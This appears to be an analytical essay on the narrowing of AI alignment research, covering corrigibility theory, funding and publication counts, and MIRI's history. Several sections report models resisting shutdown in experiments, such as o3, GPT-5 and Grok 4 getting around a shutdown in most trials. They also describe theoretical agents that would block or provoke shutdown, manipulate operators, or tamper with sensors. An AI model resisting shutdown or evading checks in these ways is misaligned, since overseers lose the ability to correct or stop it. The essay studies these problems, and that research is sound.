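Even researchers who have made no forecast face pressure to study existing models, partly because questions about them get quick answers. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply.

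Within about a year, researchers had found an effect, proposed an explanation and tested it by rewriting a prompt. Thorstad points out that the experiments provide little evidence about dangerous situations, since no model in them could do significant harm. But they gave researchers specific results to debate.

Researchers tend to postpone questions about systems that do not exist yet. Shah and colleagues defer the risks of superintelligence, of AI that edits its own weights, and of "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it revises its concepts while working. They assume progress will be gradual, so they expect to have warning of these risks. Self-modification and trust in a smarter successor are central topics in agent foundations, so their plan postpones much of what that branch studies. They do address smarter successors to some extent, hoping that one generation of aligned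 AI will help align the next.

### Tools, skills and computing power

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, show how much safety researchers can borrow from the rest of the field. They insert a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and see what a model does next. Because the tasks, agent software and models already existed, they ran 63,000 tests without writing any new tasks. The same method will work on better agents and harder benchmarks as AI companies publish them.

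Improving on *Logical Induction* requires unusual training in mathematical logic, and a bigger data centre would not make the work much easier. Universities and companies meanwhile train many people to run experiments on neural networks. These people can start contributing to prosaic alignment fairly quickly, so a research manager with money to spend will find that branch much easier to expand.

### What counts as a result?

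In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a post that hardly anyone was seriously trying to align superhuman AI. He was sceptical of the turn to mathematical proofs by Paul Christiano, a former leader of OpenAI's alignment team, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He had even less hope for MIRI's work on decision theory, because he thought alignment was a machine-learning problem that nobody could solve without working on machine-learning systems.

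He also saw problems with the experimental work. He expected training on human ratings to fail once people could no longer judge the outputs, and he found it embarrassing that the best available plan was to improvise after that. He wanted researchers to think of methods that might work on superhuman systems and then test them on current ones.

Aschenbrenner inferred how people would make AI safe from how they had made it capable. The weak point in this inference is that safety may be harder to test than capability. An engineer who tries a crude trick to improve a model's predictions quickly finds out whether it worked. But Aschenbrenner himself says people will not be able to check a superhuman system's outputs reliably, so they might not find out whether a trick had made it safe.

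Experiments and proofs also provide different kinds of evidence. A measured change in behaviour is evidence about the models tested and weaker evidence about similar ones. A theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents nobody has built, but possibly no real system does. Shah and colleagues prioritise areas that already have empirical support and areas that seem necessary for reducing risk. A new theorem, however general, starts at a disadvantage under the first criterion.

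### The price in capability

Because AI companies compete, they are unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes their models much worse. For example, Shah and colleagues say that removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether would be ideal, but that this has proved technically hard to achieve and might damage too many legitimate uses.

The same demand appears in theoretical work. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, complained that nobody had specified goals that were both open to correction and "competitive with alternatives". Hudson's solution converts nearly any goal into one that is open to correction. The AI pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goals at no cost. It therefore gains nothing by actually blocking them, and the conversion should not reduce its performance.

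Developers reasonably want safety methods that do little harm to a model's performance, but that harm is easier to measure than the benefit. A developer can compare a model's test scores before and after safety training within days. The benefit may come only with later models, since today's agents are too weak for their resistance to shutdown to be an immediate threat. A method that lowers performance now but makes later models safer will therefore tend to look worse than it is.

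### Does the theory have anywhere to go?

Even a correct theorem may have no obvious application to a trained network. Many results in agent foundations concern an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. A programmer who wrote the agent by hand could give it the utility function that a theorem recommends. Nobody knows how to change a trained network's weights to give it a particular utility function, or whether a utility function would describe its behaviour well.

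Theorists can try to bridge the gap by assuming something about what training produces. Thorstad examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. For every set that favours shutting down, they construct another by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. An agent with the new rewards prefers to carry on if it cares enough about the future. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the sets favour shutdown.

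Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model which has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. Networks extend what they have learned to similar cases, though imperfectly. This shows that the theorem needs a better account of how networks generalise, which would have to come largely from studying networks. It does not show that a trained model would accept shutdown.

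### A system that accepts correction, in theory

The problem of shutting down an AI system illustrates these pressures. Suppose developers give a system a flawed goal, notice the flaw and try to switch the system off. For almost any goal, a system that can plan would achieve more by staying on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. They wanted to remove the incentive rather than restrain a system that was still inclined to resist. They compared such restraint to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

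"Corrigibility" (2015) reduced the problem of correcting an AI system to a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that met five requirements. The system should shut down when someone presses the button. It should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any assistants or successors it builds should obey the button too. If no one presses the button, the system should pursue its normal goal.

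Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal and U_S the one for shutting down. The obvious rule is to follow U_S if someone presses the button and U_N if nobody does. But if carrying on is worth 10 to the system and shutting down is worth 1, it has a reason to protect the button from its programmers. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening them. The two values have to match, and they have to keep matching as the system's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, achieves this by adding a correction to U_S:

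f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the action the system takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E is the expected value. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1, the correction is 9, which makes both options worth 10. Soares and colleagues proved that the system then shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its normal goal just to change the chance that the button is pressed.

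However, the system now chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly more effort. That effort slightly lowers U_N. Machinery that keeps running after a shutdown would be terrible under U_S, but the correction fully offsets that loss. The system therefore leaves the safety feature out, no matter how little effort this saves or how dangerous it is.

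The system also has an odd reason to press its own button, because it values its options by looking only at cases where the button stays unpressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and nothing on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so building the arm appears to be worth 10. In a more serious case, it might arrange to do something destructive after any bad luck, so that its programmers would shut it down.

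Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two utility functions would work. They could not say exactly how much effort a system should spend keeping its successors obedient, or define shutdown for a system halfway through constructing a building. Theorists have since proved that particular agents meet similar requirements under stated conditions. But the 2015 paper gives a machine-learning team little to work on, because it doesn't explain how to train a network to have the right utility function, and its proofs require exact probabilities and a clear definition of shutdown.

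### The version a team can train

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) observes that many proposals for ensuring that AI agents can be shut down are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Its approach builds on a theorem from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, by the philosopher Thornley (2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything an agent does before it shuts down. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. In practice, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length, even when a longer trajectory offers more. Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to ignore the probabilities of different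 lengths in its decisions, so it acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

Cullen and colleagues turned this condition into a reward. In their simplest experiments, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

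r(c) = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

In this formula, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run start with equal rewards. The rest of the formula penalises repetition. Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is below 1, and the gridworld experiments used 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs, then in the third run the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short one about 1.11. An agent that remembered its choices could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time.

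An expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the same idea to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Training lowered Qwen's probability of choosing the longer option from 0.995 to 0.487. The training did not cover whether the models would give something up to delay their shutdown, but it still cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. This is a considerable improvement in the direction that Thornley's theorem predicts, but it is well short of the theoretical ideal, in which an agent never gives anything up to delay its shutdown.

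Deep learning influenced the theory but did not displace it. The theory could be applied to a trained network because its condition concerns choices that trainers can observe. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than full alignment, partly because trainers can easily see how long a run lasts and so can give accurate rewards.

On grids they had not seen before, the agents trained with this reward also scored 11% or 18% higher for "usefulness" than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. But this measure is the value of the coins an agent collects as a share of what was available in the run length it chose. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 400. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 201 on average, while one that always chooses the long run collects 400, yet both get a perfect score. Thorstad objects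 on these grounds that the method carries a high "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in that sense too, but the team has not yet tested this.

The trained version also leaves a problem open, because POST does not by itself stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers concedes this in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, but expects the risk to be manageable because exact copies would inherit the training and such an agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has proved or measured that agents would behave this way.

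### The version a team can measure

A team can also measure whether models stop when asked, without relying on theory. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six kinds of shutdown request and a tool for checking that a request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

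Developers can use results like these to see which model and which setting need work. The results also revealed a practical problem that did not arise in the 2015 model, which had a single trusted button. Without the checking tool, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the team had hidden in files, and an outsider can easily sabotage a system that obeys every request to stop.

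The test begins when the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The test also covers only resistance that serves user-assigned tasks, and a model that acquired misaligned goals in training might resist more. Soares and colleagues were worried about this kind of agent, one that has the wrong goal and understands its programmers well enough to keep them from trying to press the button.

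## How far has alignment research narrowed?

"Narrowing" can mean that theory makes up a smaller share of alignment research, that fewer people work on theory, or that research on today's models has become less varied. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if theorists make up 10% of a field that grows by 20% a year and their number stays the same, their share falls to 4% in five years.

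### Publications

The most detailed count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its compilers sorted about 800 links to papers and posts, from the year to the end of November 2025, into some 70 research agendas. They counted technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and left out misuse, policy and strategy. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the outputs under each agenda without giving totals by approach, but they are easy to add up:

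| Approach | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and restricting current models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

(These totals leave out 54 outputs in the entries for individual companies, many of which also appear under an approach.)

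The top three rows, nearly all of them about trained models, add up to 79%. The 8% for theory overstates the share of agent foundations, because it includes mathematical work on neural networks and on particular training methods. The entries called "agent foundations" and "tiling agents" (the work on self-modification) together have 14 outputs, or just under 2%. Adding three other programmes meant to apply regardless of how a system is built brings this to 37, or about 5%.

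Arb's method could bias these shares in either direction. Arb's compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper, and early theoretical work often doesn't fit that description. On the other hand, they went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where many theorists publish, while their keyword search for papers would miss the work of an engineer who made a model more reliable without using the words "AI safety". Some outputs also appear under more than one agenda. A reader from the company AE Studio found that three titles in the entry on its work were made up, apparently by a language model, but the links led to real papers, so the totals are unaffected.

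### People and money

Theory looks much smaller when measured by staff than by publications. Arb Research estimates the number of full-time researchers on most agendas, usually as a wide range, and the ranges for the theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. That total excludes agent foundations itself, for which Arb gives no estimate but names eight researchers, some of whom also work on the other agendas. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", its name for repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs, which is only one part of prosaic alignment. Even at the top of every range, theory has less than a sixth as many people. Yet the agendas under iterative alignment had no more than 43 outputs, compared with 65 for theory, probably because much of the work goes into products instead of papers.

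These estimates are very rough. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), put iterative alignment at more than 1,000 people. Half of them are unlikely to have left in a year when, by Arb's own estimate, the field grew by about 20%. More likely, the compilers changed whom they counted. That is hard to decide because most of these people work on post-training at AI companies, where the same work can make a model safer, more useful and easier to sell.

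The essay *What just happened?* (2026), by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning. One example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some researchers justified it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If the essay is right, theory's share has fallen partly because work that companies would have done anyway has been labeled safety research. Leaving everyone in post-training out of the count would considerably raise the proportion of people working on theory, but they would still be a small minority.

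The best figures on money are those in the 2024 *Shallow review*, which collected publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024:

| Recipient | Main work | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | Robustness and interpretability | $10.3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Benchmarks, safeguards and field-building | $9.8 million |
| Redwood Research | Controlling models that may be misaligned | $6.4 million |
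| Apollo Research | Tests for deception, interpretability | $4.9 million |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Theory of neural networks | $1.7 million |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory of agents | $123,000 |
| Dovetail | Agent foundations | $60,000 |
| QACI | A formal goal for an AI to pursue | $55,000 |

The last three together received $238,000, about a fortieth of what FAR received. They are also tiny groups. The learning-theoretic agenda had three people and Dovetail two, while FAR had 25, so the funding gap per researcher is smaller. Company budgets are mostly missing, and including them would increase the imbalance. "Guaranteed safe" AI is a large exception, with more than $10 million. Its researchers want an AI system to prove that its actions meet a formal specification before it is allowed to act. They use a lot of mathematics, but most of them don't study what an agent is.

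Arb stopped collecting funding totals in 2025. Its list does include a call by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in these records, which offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

None of these surveys directly shows a decline in theory's share, because nobody applied the same method ten years ago. The number of links in the annual reviews rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb attributes the increase partly to searching harder. The best available evidence for the longer trend is what happened to the organisation that started agent foundations.

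### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in it, and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, it focused mainly on a new set of "engineering-heavy" research directions. At the end of 2017, MIRI announced that it hoped to hire about ten more research staff over two years.

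With this work, MIRI was in effect looking for a way to build AI other than deep learning. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, on the part that most excited him, which was finding practical foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be very transparent. It kept the research private by default, so a count of publications from those years would have missed its largest research effort.

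MIRI did some work on prosaic alignment in this period, but as a sideline. Its researcher Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic ones.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete progress than expected and announced a search for "new angles of attack". Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others turned to new experiments.

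Lack of money does not explain this decision. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and by December it had received about $6.4 million in support that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. It chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. Even at the end of 2024, according to a summary of MIRI (2024), it had reserves for about two years.

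MIRI's next decision took it largely out of alignment research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that it would now prioritize public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to a long halt in frontier AI development. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", but that it still supported some. It is unclear how much, though a member of its communications team, answering a question from Roko (2024), said it was "much less than before".

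MIRI stopped leading theoretical research but did not move into empirical work. In 2020 its leaders were "quite pessimistic" about most of the field's proposals and did not expect their next research directions to resemble the popular ones. This does not fit a simple account of channeling, in which theorists give up and start testing language models.

### Which theoretical programmes continue?

Several ideas that MIRI published have outlasted its change of strategy. One is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the worlds it can describe and updates those probabilities as it learns. Its guarantees can fail if the real world is not one of the worlds it can describe, as is normal for an embedded agent like Emmy. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst case in the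 set, so it can do reasonably well even if none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda builds on this and aims to define what it means for two agents to be aligned.

Arb Research lists six outputs from that agenda in 2025, including proofs of how much an agent loses by planning this way. It also reports that some of the agenda's funding comes from the UK government, through its AI Security Institute (AISI) and its research funder ARIA. The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support the agenda.

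Other programmes are about as small. Abram Demski continues his work on trust between an agent and its successors. Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, tries to define ideas such as "agency" precisely enough to prove theorems about them, and has run a fellowship for new researchers. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study how an idealised agent with unlimited computing power fails once it is part of the world it reasons about. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which two minds with very different models of the world must share certain concepts. If these conditions hold widely, researchers might be able to find a human concept inside an AI and direct its planning towards that concept.

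The "high-actuation spaces" research programme starts from a worry about channeling itself. Its researchers point out that interpretability tools depend on a stable kind of machinery, namely matrix arithmetic on graphics chips. Those tools might not transfer if later AI ran on something else, such as hardware modelled on the brain. The researchers want to describe a system's goals in a way that would still apply after such a change. Arb estimates that between one and ten people work on this.

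Theoretical research with stronger institutional support is mostly about trained systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, wants to estimate how likely a network is to behave disastrously when the behaviour is too rare to find by testing. If a model fails on one input in a billion, testers who try a million random inputs have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a failure. ARC's researchers are trying to derive the probability from the network's structure, with a guarantee that the estimate is at least as accurate as one from sampling.

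UK AISI has between five and ten theorists of its own, by Arb's estimate. They try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training and network capacity. *Learning Theory*, one of the research areas in AISI's Alignment Project, covers how the training process shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. This kind of theory would have to change a good deal if developers stopped training networks.

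In a note at the end of the 2025 review, Demski writes that he and his usual colleagues had drifted apart for years but found in the spring that they had arrived at a "shared space". This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that the small community of theorists is still intellectually active.

### Share, effort and variety

Theory's share of alignment research has very probably fallen, though by an unknown amount. Theoretical programmes are small, the rest of the field is growing quickly, and MIRI, once the main institution for theoretical work, has mostly left it.

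It is harder to say whether the absolute effort has fallen. Four theoretical programmes have staff estimates in both annual reviews: the learning-theoretic agenda, ARC's theory group, Wentworth's work on concepts, and formal work on corrigibility. None of the estimates changed, but three of them are "one to ten", a range so wide that the number of staff could have doubled or collapsed without changing the estimate.

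Funding figures suggest a decline since 2020. The four theoretical recipients in the table above had less than $2 million in announced funding over two years, far less than MIRI alone spent in one. The comparison is imperfect because much of MIRI's budget went to its search for new foundations, and some grants are undisclosed. New public funding for theory about trained systems may have made up some of the difference. Agent foundations in the strict sense has probably stayed the same size or shrunk, while theory about neural networks has probably grown.

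Research among the majority has not obviously become less varied. The top three rows of the publication table cover 51 separate agendas, and the largest, attacks on models, accounts for 9% of their outputs. New topics also attract researchers quickly. Work on "emergent misalignment", the discovery that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, was new and already had 17 outputs. Part of the apparent variety comes from Arb dividing the field more finely than before. The staff estimates also show far more concentration, with iterative alignment having far more people than any other agenda. Still, researchers on these 51 agendas disagree about a great deal, including whether to look inside models at all.

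These approaches all start from a trained network. Research has narrowed most clearly in attempts to do without one. Under its heading for approaches that avoid deep learning, the 2024 *Shallow review* had a single full entry, a plan by the company Conjecture to build AI out of explicit programs whose steps people could follow. A year later, Arb Research listed that project among those with no public output. The researchers under the new heading, "safety by construction", mostly want guarantees about what a system does, and only some of them want a different kind of system.

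### Several causes fit the same counts

These figures do not show that deep learning caused the change, because several other causes would produce the same pattern. Those causes also overlap with deep learning. Companies hire people to work on neural networks because products built on them sell, and many people expect advanced AI soon because the networks keep improving.

Hiring by AI companies accounts for much of the growth in prosaic research. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers, but at companies this big, even a few per cent can outnumber all the theorists. Hiring does not fully explain the shift, because the balance has also changed outside the companies. FAR, Redwood and Apollo are all non-profits that work mostly on existing models. Company hiring may still influence research there, since a young researcher at a non-profit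 may well choose experimental work with a later company job in mind.

Funders' preferences are another plausible cause. *What just happened?* dates the turn to "pragmatic and empirical" research to around the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, before most researchers believed that scaling would be enough. According to the essay, when Jan Leike argued in a 2019 talk at DeepMind that advanced AI might be about six years away, almost nobody there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. If the money and institutions came first, belief in scaling cannot have started the shift, though it may have sped it up. But deep learning was already outperforming other methods in image and speech recognition when OpenAI was founded, so the order of events is only weak evidence that funders started it. Open Philanthropy was also MIRI's largest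 supporter in the year MIRI's main project failed. Showing that funders caused the decline would require knowing which theoretical proposals they turned down, and those records are mostly private.

Short expected timelines fit MIRI's explanation best. A researcher who expects advanced AI in five years may drop a twenty-year programme while still believing it is the right one. The same pressure should affect all slow work, including experiments, and there is some sign of this. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts, and some of its members argued for a more "pragmatic" approach. However, the team also cited negative results, which could explain the change just as well. In 2020 MIRI gave both short timelines and a lack of results as reasons.

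MIRI's project also bears on Dosi's exclusion effect, because its leaders were not blind to alternatives to deep learning. They spent about three years and a good part of their budget looking for one before giving up, although they had at most a few dozen people and were competing with an industry that had far more money and staff.

The influence of deep learning itself would be easiest to detect among researchers who stayed in theory, kept the same interests and similar funding, and still changed their subject. Shard theory is one possible case. It began as an account of how an agent's values form out of many separate influences, and the 2024 review describes its descendants as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". *What just happened?* offers another possible case. It supports agent foundations mainly as a way to align neural networks that developers will build anyway, whereas MIRI had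 once hoped to replace those networks. Two cases are too few to measure anything. A proper test would require following individual theorists over time and recording their topics, their funders and their stated reasons for any switch.

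## Is the narrowing a bias or a sound response to evidence?

A field can narrow because its members are fooling themselves or because they have learned what works, and counts of papers and staff can't distinguish the two. Some alignment researchers think their colleagues have drifted towards easy or commercially useful problems. Others think the move to experiments on neural networks was right and came too late. The majority may also be right but still ought to fund some work it does not believe in.

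### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth makes the best-known accusation of bias in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), his "postmortem" of the field. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, they work on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

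Much of his explanation is about selection and does not require anyone to reason badly. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, the form of amplified oversight in which models criticise each other's answers. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that Bob is producing something but can hardly measure whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be doing work like Bob's.

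Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, because he sees the same drift in individual newcomers. In his example, Carol also starts on latent knowledge, and realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them with no reliable feedback to train on. They might never notice a failure. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the hard part.

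The selection story is plausible, but as Wentworth points out, it predicts the same drift whether the easy problems are the right ones or the wrong ones. To show that the drift is a bias, one must also show that work like Bob's misses the real obstacles. Wentworth assumes this and refers readers to other posts for the arguments. The flinching story is harder to test. He says that people who flinch will always find another rationalisation, and if so, no reason Carol gives for her choice could count as evidence against his explanation.

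A critic replies in a review below the postmortem that much of this behaviour is "correct prioritization by tractability". If nobody can find a way to start on latent knowledge, another year of work on it may be worth less than a modest improvement to debate. The critic adds that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment, the bad work is also the work that spreads. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have. That is a large exception, since interpretability made up about a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's count for 2025.

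Some of the disagreement is about what counts as alignment work. *PSA* (2026), for example, says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. One critic objected that *PSA* counts the Alignment Research Center's speculative approach to interpretability as alignment but leaves out everyone who builds on existing interpretability methods.

### Arguments that justify too much

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, focuses more on how researchers justify their choices than on which problems are easy. Many defend a project by its marginal effect, saying for example that it speeds up AI a little but helps safety more. This argument depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and there are so many possible guesses that people can pick one that supports what they already wanted to do.

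Ngo's main example is the "overhang". If some input to AI, such as computing power, is plentiful but not fully used, developers might later exploit it all at once and make a dangerous leap. Some safety researchers therefore argued for faster progress now, so that later progress would be slower. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. If all of them were right, very little would be left to hold it back.

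Another example seems weaker. Some researchers defended work on language models by calling them a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo treats this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely think that a model trained mostly on human text, and then with some reinforcement learning, is still safer than an agent that learned everything by trial and error.

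If Ngo is right, much of the narrowing comes from people's desire for money, prestige and influence. This would be a bias but not an exclusion effect in Dosi's sense, because the same people might have drifted towards commercially useful work under any technology.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo. He agrees that he follows much the same policy as Paul Christiano, the most influential of the researchers Ngo criticises, and that he should stop if it has made things worse, but he is not convinced that it has. He argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any real progress on alignment will help to sell those products. He also thinks things could have gone much worse. For example, models might have had no readable reasoning for people to monitor, or been almost useless on tasks that a computer cannot check.

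Marks asked for a careful estimate of how much good the research has done. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably make one, and that most of what went better than expected was luck. This makes it hard for him to show that the research did harm, and he does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He argues instead that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls "pessimization", should not have great power.

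Marks and Ngo also disagree about what good research looks like. Marks thinks practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones. He also defends studying simple methods first, because if debate seems to improve a model, researchers need to know whether the debating helped or whether the human ratings collected along the way would have improved it as much on their own. Ngo thinks that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and would like more researchers to resemble Darwin, who was fascinated by birds and beetles that others found mundane. Marks is surely right about how to test debate, but his argument doesn't establish how many people should be testing it.

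### The case for working on the AI that is coming

Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in a 2016 post, well before language models became impressive. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build advanced AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also thought nobody would know how to align it. A 10% chance was enough for his argument, because the problem would be serious if it arose and researchers could start working on it immediately.

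Researchers could start before learning details such as the design of the network, because the alignment proposals of the time depended little on them. Even if the right method depended on such a detail, knowing it in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/q, where q is the probability of the most likely possibility. For example, if four designs were equally likely and each needed a different method, a researcher who picked one method would have a one-in-four chance of working on the right one. Learning the design first would therefore make the work at most four times as productive on average.

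Christiano also expected other kinds of advanced AI to share many techniques with prosaic AI, so the work would probably not be wasted. He thought alignment work mattered most if AI came soon, which was also when AI was most likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that confidence in this was unreasonable because it would require ruling out every possible method. He added that if they were right, strong evidence of infeasibility would be extremely valuable, since developers would have to be persuaded to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

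Christiano's argument has held up well, and even Ngo says that events have vindicated the forecast behind it. Like DeepMind's plan, it is a case of channeling with explicit reasoning. But Christiano argued only that prosaic AI should be the largest focus of alignment research, which leaves room for others. He was also recommending a kind of system to study, and people can study it with proofs as well as experiments. Ngo thinks Christiano also overlooked the possibility that a deep theory of intelligence could help align a network that engineers had built without one.

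One critic of Wentworth's postmortem went much further and called agent foundations a "castle in the clouds". In this critic's view, the early arguments about AI relied on loose analogies with evolution and on unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power and a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the world. Neural networks, by contrast, run on finite computers, people can inspect and alter their insides, and decision theory does not describe their behaviour well. The critic added that even a correct theorem could not be put into practice.

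The complaint about assumptions is partly unfair. Demski and Garrabrant chose to study agents that have no such boundary, and *Logical Induction* was about reasoners with limited computing power. The complaint about practice is stronger, since nobody can yet give a trained network the utility function that a theorem recommends. The critic also suggested that people stayed with theory so long because speculating is more fun than running experiments, and because some had joined the field over game-theoretic arguments that they were reluctant to give up. Wentworth's account of flinching is a similar psychological explanation for the opposite choice. Both explanations may be true of some people, but neither helps much in deciding which research is better.

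### What has gone better than expected

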